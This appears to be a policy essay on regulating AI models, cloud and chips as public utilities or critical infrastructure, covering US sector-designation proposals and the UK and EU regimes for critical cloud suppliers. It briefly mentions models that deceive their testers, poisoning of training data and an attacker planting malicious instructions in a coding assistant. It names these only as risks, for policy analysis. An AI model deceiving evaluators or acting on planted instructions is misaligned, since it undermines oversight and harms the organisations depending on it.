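# Regulating AI models and compute as critical infrastructure or public utilities

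## What utility and infrastructure rules are, and who wants them for AI

Governments developed public utility regulation and critical-infrastructure policy for businesses such as railways, power companies, telephone networks and banks. A growing number of lawyers, think tanks and politicians want to apply these rules to the largest AI models and to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services used to train and run those models. The proposals have similar names but would do different things. Some would have the government help protect AI companies from attack. Others would require the companies either to keep a service running or to sell it to all customers on fair terms.

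People who say "AI is a utility" may be making a sales forecast, calling for protection or calling for control. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made a sales forecast at an infrastructure summit that the investment firm BlackRock held in Washington on 11 March 2026. He expected intelligence to become "a utility, like electricity or water", with OpenAI metering each customer's use and charging for it, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also said at the summit that AI had recently crossed into "major economic utility", where "utility" means usefulness, and that OpenAI hoped to make it "too cheap to meter".

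A utilities lawyer would interpret Altman's comparison with electricity differently. The classic American power company must serve anyone in its territory who pays the bill, and a public commission decides what it may charge. Altman's comparison includes metered billing but not regulation by a commission.

### The AI stack

Any rule for "AI" has to specify which part of the business it covers. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the supply of AI into four layers, known in the industry as the stack: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They illustrate the layers with a request to ChatGPT for a joke about AI. ChatGPT, the application, passes the request to a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that can support many different products. At the time of writing, this was GPT-4.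 The model runs in a cloud, meaning data centres that rent out computing power, in this case Microsoft's Azure. Azure needs chips that the American firm Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC needs to print the smallest circuits, and each machine costs up to $200 million.

The chain is more complicated for some newer systems. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said in April 2026 that it trains and serves its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It also uses chips from Google and Nvidia. A question to Claude can therefore reach the bottom of the stack by several routes, though each runs through a very large company.

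Few firms compete at the lower layers. Narechania and Sitaraman collected estimates from 2023 that put Nvidia's share of the market for the graphics chips AI companies use at 80 to 95 percent. In cloud computing, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts Amazon's share of revenue at 29 percent, Microsoft's at 20 and Google's at 13. These companies also operate at more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents out cloud computing, trains models and sells applications, so a start-up may compete with the company whose cloud it rents.

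Software developers get access to AI models in two ways. Some use a connection called an API to send requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers, and the owner can raise the price or cut them off. Others download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Its maker has much less control over them afterwards, but they still need chips or a cloud service to run it.

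Asad Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre in Tennessee. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, he compares the AI stack to the coal-age economy, with chips as the coal, the cloud as the railway, models as the plants and applications as manufacturing. When railways controlled 90 percent of coal transport, American states and Congress regulated railway prices but not the factories at the end of the chain. Everyone else in the chain had to go through the railways, and Ramzanali thinks the cloud holds that position today.

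### What made a business a public utility

Most people associate the term "public utility" with electricity, water and sewers. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a primer from October, explains that the law is older and broader. It governed railways, shipping, buses, lorries, airlines, pipelines, power, the post, the telegraph, the telephone, broadcasting and banks. At various times it also covered wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses, insurers and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Sitaraman and other American scholars call the field the law of networks, platforms and utilities, partly to stop readers from thinking only of pipes and wires.

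Sitaraman identifies three features that businesses such as blacksmiths and banks had in common. First, customers mostly wanted them for the sake of something else, as when a farmer pays for rail transport in order to sell grain. Second, they tended to sell services instead of goods, and a customer usually cannot resell a service. Third, competition restrained them poorly, for one or more of several reasons. One or a few firms might be able to meet the entire demand efficiently. The service might grow more valuable as more people joined it, as a telephone network does. Switching suppliers might cost too much, or a customer might have only one supplier within reach when buying. Some firms also had to connect with others in the same line of business before the service worked, like post offices on two sides of a border.

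American railways in the nineteenth century show how these features combine. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of America's telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, tells the story in *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), a Brookings Institution commentary. A farmer in a town with a single railway line might pay twice as much per unit of weight for the short journey to Chicago as other shippers paid for a longer journey on a route where carriers competed. Had the railway been selling coal, the farmer could have bought some from a neighbour who got a lower price, but a journey cannot be resold in that way. Public anger led Congress in 1887 to create the Interstate Commerce Commission and to forbid railways from giving any shipper an "undue or unreasonable preference or advantage".

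That prohibition is the root of what lawyers call nondiscrimination, which means offering similar customers the same terms even when they compete with the supplier. It often comes with a duty to serve, which requires the supplier to accept any customer who meets reasonable terms. In Sitaraman's account, governments had other aims besides protecting customers from abuse. They wanted networks built across a whole territory and to a reliable standard, and they sometimes shielded companies from ruinous competition to get them. They also wanted to give everyone access, help other industries grow, and keep private owners from gaining too much political power. These mixed aims are why some people describe the field as hostile to monopoly while others see regulators doing favours for business, and both can find examples.

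According to Sitaraman, lawmakers decided whether a business was a public utility by comparing it with existing ones, and never had a checklist. This approach allows a new technology to qualify without matching an old one in every respect, but it also lets advocates call almost anything important a utility, while opponents can always find a difference.

Some layers of the AI industry resemble utilities more than others. Cloud computing comes closest because it is a service, nearly every other business uses it as an input, and switching providers is slow and expensive. Chips are also an input, but they are goods, which a buyer can own and resell. Models fall in between. Access through an API resembles a service from a network owner, while a downloaded open-weight model is more like a good that can be copied for free. Most applications resemble utilities least, because new ones appear constantly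 and customers can often leave.

### Why critical infrastructure is a different category

Critical-infrastructure policy is based on the consequences of failure. A 2001 definition in American law, quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition doesn't depend on how many competitors the owner has or what it charges. A government that applies it looks for things that an enemy might attack or an accident might destroy.

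A system can fall into one category, both or neither:

- **Both.** A regional electricity grid has captive customers, and a long blackout would endanger lives.
- **Critical infrastructure only.** Information technology is one of the 16 sectors on the American list, yet software companies there mostly choose their own customers and set their own prices. Emergency services are on the list as well, and no one worries that the fire brigade will overcharge.
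- **Utility only.** The blacksmiths in Sitaraman's account qualify. So do taxis in the many cities that fix their fares. A country could lose either without any threat to its security.
- **Neither.** A restaurant is a simple case, and so is an application that writes jokes.

The same split could easily appear within AI. If most hospitals built one model into their emergency departments, its sudden failure could be a national problem even if a dozen firms sold equally good models, because hospitals cannot switch overnight. Another model might be the only practical basis for a class of advertising software. Its owner would have great power over the firms that depended on it, but losing the model would do the country little harm.

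The legal consequences differ just as much. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) notes that the American critical infrastructure designation is tied directly to measures such as voluntary sharing of threat information, which are not regulation in the usual sense. Telecoms, energy, finance and transport have this designation and are also strictly regulated, but the strict rules come from other laws. A company could therefore accept designation without losing any freedom to set prices or choose customers.

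The two concerns overlap when only a few firms supply everyone, because those firms can abuse their position and a fault at any one of them spreads widely. Narechania and Sitaraman count poor resilience among the harms of concentration for this reason. But the two concerns can call for different remedies. Someone worried about market power would like more suppliers, or strict terms for the existing ones, while someone worried about sabotage might be content with two or three suppliers that are very well defended.

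### Who proposes what

Sitaraman's primer reduces the design of utility rules for AI to choosing which layers need them and which tools suit each layer. Existing proposals differ on both choices.

Narechania and Sitaraman propose the broadest programme. They would apply nondiscrimination rules, controls on rates and service, and structural separation, which bars a firm that controls one layer from competing in another, at whichever layers of the stack need them. They also propose public alternatives to private services and government investment in chip manufacturing. Others concentrate on one layer. Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* calls for a dedicated regulator of cloud infrastructure and for the largest technology companies to sell off their cloud businesses. For models, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's overview *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a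 January 2026 paper in which Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan recommend a fairness rule modelled on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some websites over others.

Wheeler's November 2025 Brookings commentary responds to a suggestion by OpenAI's finance chief that the government might guarantee the financing of AI infrastructure. Wheeler argues that Congress gave the railways land and cheap loans without first settling how they should treat their customers, and that public money for compute should this time come with open and nondiscriminatory access. This argument applies only to subsidized compute, though he also treats open access as a condition of competition in general. He groups computing capacity with data and algorithms as something people can share without using it up, which is doubtful because a chip that is busy with one customer's job is not free for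 another's. Ramzanali complains that cloud firms steer scarce capacity to preferred customers, and this scarcity, if anything, strengthens the comparison with the railways.

The socialist magazine Jacobin published *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* in July 2025. The article compares foundation models to electric infrastructure and proposes utility regulation along with a public jobs programme for workers displaced by AI. Many of its warnings are about models that might help a novice make a biological weapon or that deceive their testers. Utility law is an odd way to address such dangers, since none of the aims in Sitaraman's list deals with them.

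Sitaraman cites the Jacobin article and a Reuters commentary as evidence that the utility idea is spreading, but the Reuters piece is mainly about ownership. In that piece, *Automatic for the People?*, Mike Dolan discussed Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take 50 percent stakes in the big AI companies, and President Trump's evident interest in something similar. He wrote in June 2026 that government stakes might turn the firms into quasi-utilities; the full text also appeared as *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026). Owning shares in a company is different from regulating its service. A state that held half of OpenAI would gain from its profits, so it might even prefer higher prices, and a start-up that OpenAI overcharged would be no better off unless someone also wrote rules about prices. Jacobin's debate has since moved in this direction, and *Don't Just Nationalize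 AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that public ownership does not guarantee democratic control.

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its governance, says in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* that they are, but she doubts that any one country can regulate them. She proposes treaties among willing governments, under which technology companies would pay more to the places whose data and infrastructure they use and get stable laws and access in return.

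Other writers mainly want to keep services running. *Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, proposes adapting the oversight that protects the financial system from the collapse of a large institution. A new council would designate and oversee important technology firms. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union already have powers over some cloud suppliers, on narrower grounds. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses the phrase "continuity of compute" for the goal of keeping AI data centres working through attacks and accidents, and criticises the fact that no American agency is responsible for it.

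Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as a critical-infrastructure sector. Justice's *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure* credits the group's August 2026 report to Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov. The report covers chips, data centres, models and the systems that deliver them to users. Ramzanali's draft bill would designate only the cloud and, unusually, would also set utility rules. But Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud as Critical Infrastructure* cautions that "cloud" can refer to many types of provider and service, so a government would have to decide which ones it means before designating it.

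## Designating AI as critical infrastructure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. The definition covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", so in principle it could include a model's trained parameters as well as a power station. Presidents, not Congress, decide which sectors are on the list. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes how presidential directives came to cover 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services, health care, information technology, nuclear sites, transport and water.

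The current US list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors is in NSM-22, a memorandum President Biden signed in April 2024. President Trump could add a seventeenth sector by amending or replacing the memorandum, and Congress could add one by statute. A 2021 defence law required the Department of Homeland Security to review the list and recommend changes, but the department cannot make them itself.

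Each sector has a lead agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water, that helps owners identify threats, evaluate risks and respond to incidents. Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten sectors and has delegated nine of them to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to April testimony to a House subcommittee by Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Companies in a sector can form a coordinating council to meet officials, and many sectors have centres that collect and share threat reports. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists other benefits of the status, often free, including incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence.

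Almost all of this is voluntary. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says the lead agencies have authority to set minimum security requirements, but a presidential memorandum cannot give an agency regulatory powers that Congress has not granted. Congress authorized the electricity grid's mandatory security standards, for instance, in a 2005 law.

One statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, does let CISA require companies in the designated sectors to report serious cyberattacks. The detailed requirements were still pending in June 2026. The Act refers to the sectors listed in a 2013 presidential directive, which NSM-22 has since replaced, so lawyers could dispute whether the Act would cover a sector added today.

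The voluntary part works only if companies trust the government to keep their secrets. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework that had protected confidential talks since 2006. Montgomery told the subcommittee that industry leaders then cancelled meetings and refused to share findings from a cyber working group. The department introduced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson it was an open question whether ANCHOR-CI would be an improvement.

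### Two proposals for a seventeenth sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the wider of the two sectors in its August 2026 report. Its definition has four parts. The "brains" are the models, their trained parameters and the specialised software developers use to build and test them. The "brawn" is the data centres and hardware that run them. The "building blocks" are chip design and manufacturing, and "benefit delivery" means the platforms that serve models to customers. Power and communications networks would remain separate sectors, except for parts built specifically for AI, such as a power plant on a data centre's site.

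The group mainly argues that many organizations could end up with the same fault. A handful of companies train the foundation models on overlapping data, and those models now write a growing share of ordinary software. An attacker who poisoned one model's training data might therefore get insecure code into banks and hospitals at the same time. The banks and hospitals might not notice, because the code would appear to work.

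The group's report gives no example of a flaw inside a foundation model spreading across industries. The closest incident it describes happened in July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The compromised extension had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped the code from running. The incident is good evidence of how far one compromised product can reach, but the attacker tampered with the software around the model.

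The group wants CISA to lead the new sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that AI will be so widespread that its lead agency must already be able to coordinate across the whole government. The president would also direct the intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI, and the lead agency would identify the companies whose failure would matter most. The group asks Congress for a CISA task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and to develop enforceable standards with the companies. It needs Congress for this because designation alone would not make the standards enforceable. It also asks Congress for money for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund better security technology.

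The American Security Project, a national security think tank, would designate only the largest AI data centres as a critical infrastructure sector. It borrows its threshold from a 2025 executive order on permits, which covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. It also wants minimum cybersecurity standards, more money and staff for CISA, and a permanent body to connect the agencies responsible for water, energy, communications and data centres. As an alternative to presidential action, it suggests a House bill, H.R. 5927, that would extend the government's emergency production powers to AI infrastructure projects. The bill would not create a sector or settle which agency takes charge after an attack.

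Both groups cite Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. American Security Project counts three damaged facilities, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. Montgomery counts two and says one strike caused little disruption, while the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services.

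The attacks show that an enemy will treat commercial data centres as targets, but an American designation might have done little to protect the ones that were hit. American Security Project says no legal framework defines what protection the US government owes to privately owned data centres abroad. It thinks physical attacks inside the United States are more likely to come from Americans than from foreign states. Operators rarely report intrusions, so nobody knows how common they are.

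### CISA's four tests

CISA proposed a framework for judging new sectors in 2021. As Americans for Responsible Innovation restates it, a sector should pass four tests:

1. Its parts belong together because they do the same kind of job for the country.
2. Its disruption would have debilitating effects on national security, economic security, or public health or safety.
3. Existing laws, policies and institutions do not adequately manage its sector-wide risks.
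4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that designation offers.

The group applies these tests to the whole AI stack at once, but data centres and models give different answers.

Data centres are a coherent sector because they all store data and run software for other people, and their operators share the same concerns about power, cooling and cables. AI data centres are harder to separate out, because one building can both train a model and host a bank's website. A size threshold makes the line clearer but leaves out smaller sites that a hospital might depend on. Models are a less coherent sector. The leading developers are few and easy to find, but a council of developers could do little about downloaded copies of open-weight models.

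There is strong evidence that losing data centres causes serious harm. In October 2025 an internal fault in a single Amazon cloud region disrupted AT&T, Delta Air Lines, Zoom and some global banks. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars, according to Montgomery. Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that all the other critical sectors rely on the AI that data centres run.

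The evidence of dependence on models is mostly about how many people use them. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional developers used AI tools every day, but many of them could switch to a rival model if theirs failed. A better sign of dependence is the American Security Project's count of more than 440 "high-impact" public-sector uses of AI, in which a system's output is the main basis for a decision with significant effects on citizens or national security. However, neither source describes a model outage with consequences like those of the Amazon failure.

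Some of the evidence about models concerns theft rather than outages. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, as a valuable target for foreign adversaries. Theft fits the 2001 statutory definition badly, because the definition is about "incapacity or destruction" and copying a model leaves the original running. Still, the theft of a model that is good at hacking could be worse than an outage and might well justify government protection.

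Existing sectors already largely cover data centres. Montgomery places them partly in the information technology sector and partly in communications, and CISA is responsible for both. This weakens the American Security Project's complaint that no federal agency is in charge. Cloud providers that serve federal agencies must meet physical security and backup requirements, but these do not apply to commercial data centres. Creating a new sector would not extend them without legislation. Financial regulators in some countries do have powers over cloud suppliers.

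The information technology sector could include model developers too. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. But officials have so far paid more attention to how those sectors use AI than to the security of the companies that make it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) is also about how the sectors use AI. The lead agencies had to submit assessments of AI risks in their sectors, and GAO, Congress's audit office, found that Homeland Security's guidance for these assessments still had gaps. The case for a governance gap is therefore stronger for models.

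In NSM-22, the government recently declined to add two other sectors that CISA had proposed evaluating, space systems and the bioeconomy. Officials said that space was already part of too many sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no regulator comparable to those for space, and that it faces unusual threats such as poisoned training data and distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers. This is a good answer on the bioeconomy but a weaker one on space, because the group's own case depends on AI being part of every sector.

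Data centres have more to gain from coordination. They need the grid but can also harm it, since a sudden disconnection by several large sites can destabilise a region's power supply. The American Security Project reports that data centres have begun disconnecting unexpectedly from the eastern and Texan grids. Operators and power companies have to plan together for these disconnections.

Model developers would benefit from intelligence about foreign hackers, but they can get some of it without designation. An April 2026 White House memorandum directs agencies to share information with companies about foreign campaigns to distil American models. CyberScoop reported in February that CISA was also planning an information-sharing centre for AI.

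### Objections to designation

*Critical Risks*, published in early 2024 by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argues that almost anything can count as critical infrastructure. It points out that CISA's profile of the chemical sector includes perfume and bookbinding, while the commercial facilities sector includes casinos and 2.1 million office and retail buildings. By CISA's figures, three of the 16 sectors make up more than half of the American economy. An official database of important assets became similarly broad, growing from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos, according to the Congressional Research Service.

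Mercatus has a sensible explanation for this. Officials designed the system after 2001 to collect and share information, which makes it useful to include more companies than necessary. If Congress uses the same categories for regulation, a rule for AI in "critical infrastructure" could apply to most of the economy. This is a strong objection to binding rules but a much weaker one to voluntary help, because an overly broad sector wastes officials' time but compels no one. Mercatus wants Congress to define a far shorter list of essential systems. CISA has been moving in a similar direction. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, its acting director, Nick Andersen, described a new focus on the "crown jewels" of infrastructure.

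The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, objects to the information-sharing itself. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have spent months pushing for designation. His sources told him designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose report he discusses, is not an industry group, and its proposal addresses threats such as sabotage and model theft. Designation also gives the police no new power to search or wiretap anyone.

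Yet it is reasonable to worry that companies would report lawful protesters as threats. In its list of physical threats, the American Security Project describes "protesters and anti-AI groups" as having attacked data centres with homemade explosives. A company might report people who object to a data centre at a planning meeting as well as people who throw bombs, though only the bombers belong in a threat report. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the meetings where companies and agencies share information are confidential. Congress could answer much of this objection by barring them from sharing information about lawful protest.

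Hayden, now a vice president at the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology, expects agencies to fight over who leads. The Commerce and Treasury departments have had more prominent roles in AI policy under Trump, and every agency has to accept the choice of leader. He saw similar disputes hold up an attempt to create a space sector. He does not oppose covering AI and predicts that frontier models will one day count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector. Using an existing sector would avoid part of the fight, since CISA already leads for information technology.

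CISA may not have enough people for the job. It has lost about a third of its workforce under Trump, as McKay reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). Montgomery cites press reports that the division responsible for working with companies lost as much as 95 percent of its staff. An expert quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) complains that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". This lack of capacity is the most serious practical objection, because designation mostly offers help and coordination. American Security Project does propose more money and staff for CISA alongside its new sector.

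### Where the decision stands in December 2026

President Trump has not added AI or data centres to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. Members of a House subcommittee considered designating AI data centres after Montgomery recommended it in April, according to MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label*. In May, Representative Subramanyam introduced the *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which would require a strategy for defending data centres but would not add them to the list.

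CISA's leadership has shown little enthusiasm for designating all of AI as critical infrastructure. Andersen told a conference that the data centres, communications and other things that make AI work are "probably critical", but he treated AI itself as a product of that infrastructure. His view is closer to the American Security Project's proposal than to the wider one.

CISA has also had a small part in the government's work on AI. It did not get initial access to Mythos when other agencies did, and it never replaced a chief AI officer who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). CISA was also missing from the new task force on AI's cybersecurity risks that the White House publicised in the autumn. In Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), experts said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure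 operators without CISA. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to run CISA, and the Senate scheduled his confirmation hearing for 19 November.

### Britain's designation of data centres

Britain has already done something close to what the American Security Project proposes. In September 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the status that water, energy and the emergency services already had. It was the first new designation since 2015. The government set up a team of senior officials to monitor threats to data centres and coordinate the response to incidents, and it promised operators priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers also hoped the status would reassure investors.

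The designation covers data centres whether or not they run AI, but it doesn't cover models. It put no new security duties on operators. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in Parliament in November 2025 to create such duties by bringing larger data centres under regulation.

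## Binding duties to keep AI and cloud services running

Britain's financial regulators can already impose binding duties on the largest cloud companies. The duties are meant to ensure operational resilience, which is the ability to prevent disruption, keep essential services running through it, and recover. Companies under this oversight are legally known as critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

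Ordinary banking rules affect suppliers only through the banks they serve. Each bank must check its own suppliers and plan for their failure, but it cannot easily tell how many other banks depend on the same ones. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw those companies directly. Parliament created powers for direct oversight in 2023, and HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) traces them to that warning.

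### How the Treasury designates a supplier

The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, may designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities and the number and type of financial firms that use them, but the test does not include prices or market share.

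Designation usually starts with a recommendation from the regulators, though the Treasury can act without one. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the company, which normally has three months to respond. The Treasury then expects to decide within another three months. Parliament does not debate or vote on the designation.

The Treasury designates a particular legal entity and tells it which of its services matter to the financial system. The regulators oversee only those services. Amazon's designation therefore does not cover its shops or cloud services that only retailers use.

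The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply to a company only after it is designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). No company was designated for the first 18 months. According to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime* (2025), an Amazon cloud outage disrupted Lloyds Banking Group in October 2025, and members of Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to the government the same day to ask why Amazon had not yet been designated.

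The first four designations came into force on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists one subsidiary each of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which supply cloud services. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. These five mostly supply financial software, data and payment services.

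### What a designated supplier must do

The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly supervise the companies. Their rules, published in November 2024, describe the outcomes a supplier must achieve and let it decide much of the engineering.

A supplier has to map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each service the regulators oversee, and set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for it. It must then test whether it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario, such as the loss of several data centres. It also has to rehearse with some of its financial customers how it would respond to a major incident.

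When a serious incident happens, the supplier must send the regulators and the affected firms an initial report, updates and a final report on the cause. It sends the regulators a self-assessment within three months of designation and another every year. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* also mentions annual review meetings about the main risks.

These duties are binding, and the regulators can demand information, investigate, order a supplier to act and, as a last resort, stop it from serving financial firms. That last power would be hard to use against Amazon, because cutting banks off from their cloud would cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent. Public criticism and detailed orders are more credible threats.

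### The European Union's weaker orders

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Its supervisors moved faster than Britain's and designated 19 technology suppliers in November 2025. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly oversee these suppliers, and one authority takes the lead for each.

The lead authority can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, the authority can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. The authority can recommend improvements to the service but cannot require them. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. If it declines, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of the service.

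DORA is stricter in that a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical function must include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. The requirement applies whether or not the EU has designated the supplier, so it can protect a bank that buys access to a model from a small developer.

### Why no AI developer is on the lists

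Neither Britain nor the EU had designated a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the rounds described above. Google and Microsoft also make models, but the Treasury described its first four choices as the largest cloud providers to UK finance. A model that one of the four sells through its cloud would come under the British rules only if the Treasury or the regulators had listed that service as important to the financial system.

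The Treasury Committee had asked for more in January, when its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) said the Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026. Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that an AI supplier could qualify for designation if its failure would threaten financial stability. But she said the evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, and warned that the risk could grow rapidly.

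Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, welcomed the July designations and softened the demand. She suggested that ministers might eventually have to think about adding individual AI companies to the list, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). The Treasury says it wants to designate only a small number of suppliers.

Its caution was easier to defend in April than it is now. The regulators' latest survey of financial firms found that outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 percent in 2024, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Forty percent of respondents consider dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and respondents expect that share to reach 63 percent within three years.

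However, the survey does not show that any one developer is critical. Only 7 percent of the reported systems were in the most important category, and "third-party AI" includes many products besides frontier models. Model supply was also less concentrated than cloud supply in the 2024 survey. According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the top three suppliers accounted for 44 percent of named model providers and 73 percent of named cloud providers. The regulators need to know which essential services would stop if a particular model became unavailable. They should learn more once new rules on reporting incidents and outside suppliers take effect on 18 March 2027.

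A Treasury designation takes about six months after the regulators recommend it. A popular model could spread through many banks in that time, which is a reason to start the process early.

### Three banks that use the same model

Suppose three large British banks use the same model to decide which payments to block as possible fraud. The Treasury has designated the cloud company through which they access the model, but not the model's developer. The table shows what each party would have to do under British resilience rules.

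| Event | Cloud company | Model developer | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud goes down | Report the incident and restore the service | Nothing | Keep payments within their limits for disruption |
| A model update blocks honest payments | Act only if the fault affects a service the regulators oversee | Nothing | Detect the fault and switch to another method |
| The developer withdraws the model | Manage the change if it ends an overseen service | Nothing beyond its contracts | Carry out an exit plan |

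The rules work best for the cloud outage. The company will have tested for something similar, and the regulators can compare its reports with those of all three banks. But the banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. If none of them can check payments without that cloud, even a good incident report from the company will not help their customers much.

The faulty update is a harder case because the model still answers every request on time and the cloud company's equipment works normally. If the cloud company sells the model as part of an overseen service, its duty to manage changes safely could apply, but if the banks connect to the developer directly, no supplier in the chain has a duty under these rules. The banks have to notice that the model is blocking the wrong payments, which may take a while if all three compare results and see the same pattern.

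Banks already have to manage the risks of the models they use, but many find this difficult with other companies' products. In the survey that Wraight describes, 54 percent of respondents named a governance difficulty in applying the regulators' model-risk principles to suppliers' models. Only 24 percent reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77 percent for those they build. Eighty-one percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

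If the developer withdraws the model, the banks depend on their contracts and exit plans. Designating the developer would help, because a designated supplier must prepare for an orderly end to its services, including a transfer to another supplier where possible. But the developer could still leave the market, and making it accept or keep customers would require a duty to serve, which comes from utility law.

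A strict duty to keep a service running could also do harm. A developer that discovers its model is helping criminals break into banks may need to switch it off the same day, even if a bank that uses the model would prefer three months' notice. Regulators could let a developer suspend a dangerous model immediately if it kept an older version available for essential customers. But the developer would have to maintain and secure the older version, which might have the same flaw.

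Some harms fall outside the resilience rules. If the model works as its maker intended but blocks far more payments from immigrants than from other customers, the service has not been interrupted and may not be faulty. Discrimination and consumer law may apply to the banks, but testing whether the service stays up will not reveal the problem. The Treasury acknowledges this limit in a letter quoted by HSF Kramer, which says that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services.

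The protection is also limited to the financial sector. A hospital that used the same model through the same cloud could benefit from improvements the company made for banks, but the financial regulators would have no power to act on the hospital's behalf.

### Reliability standards for the electricity grid

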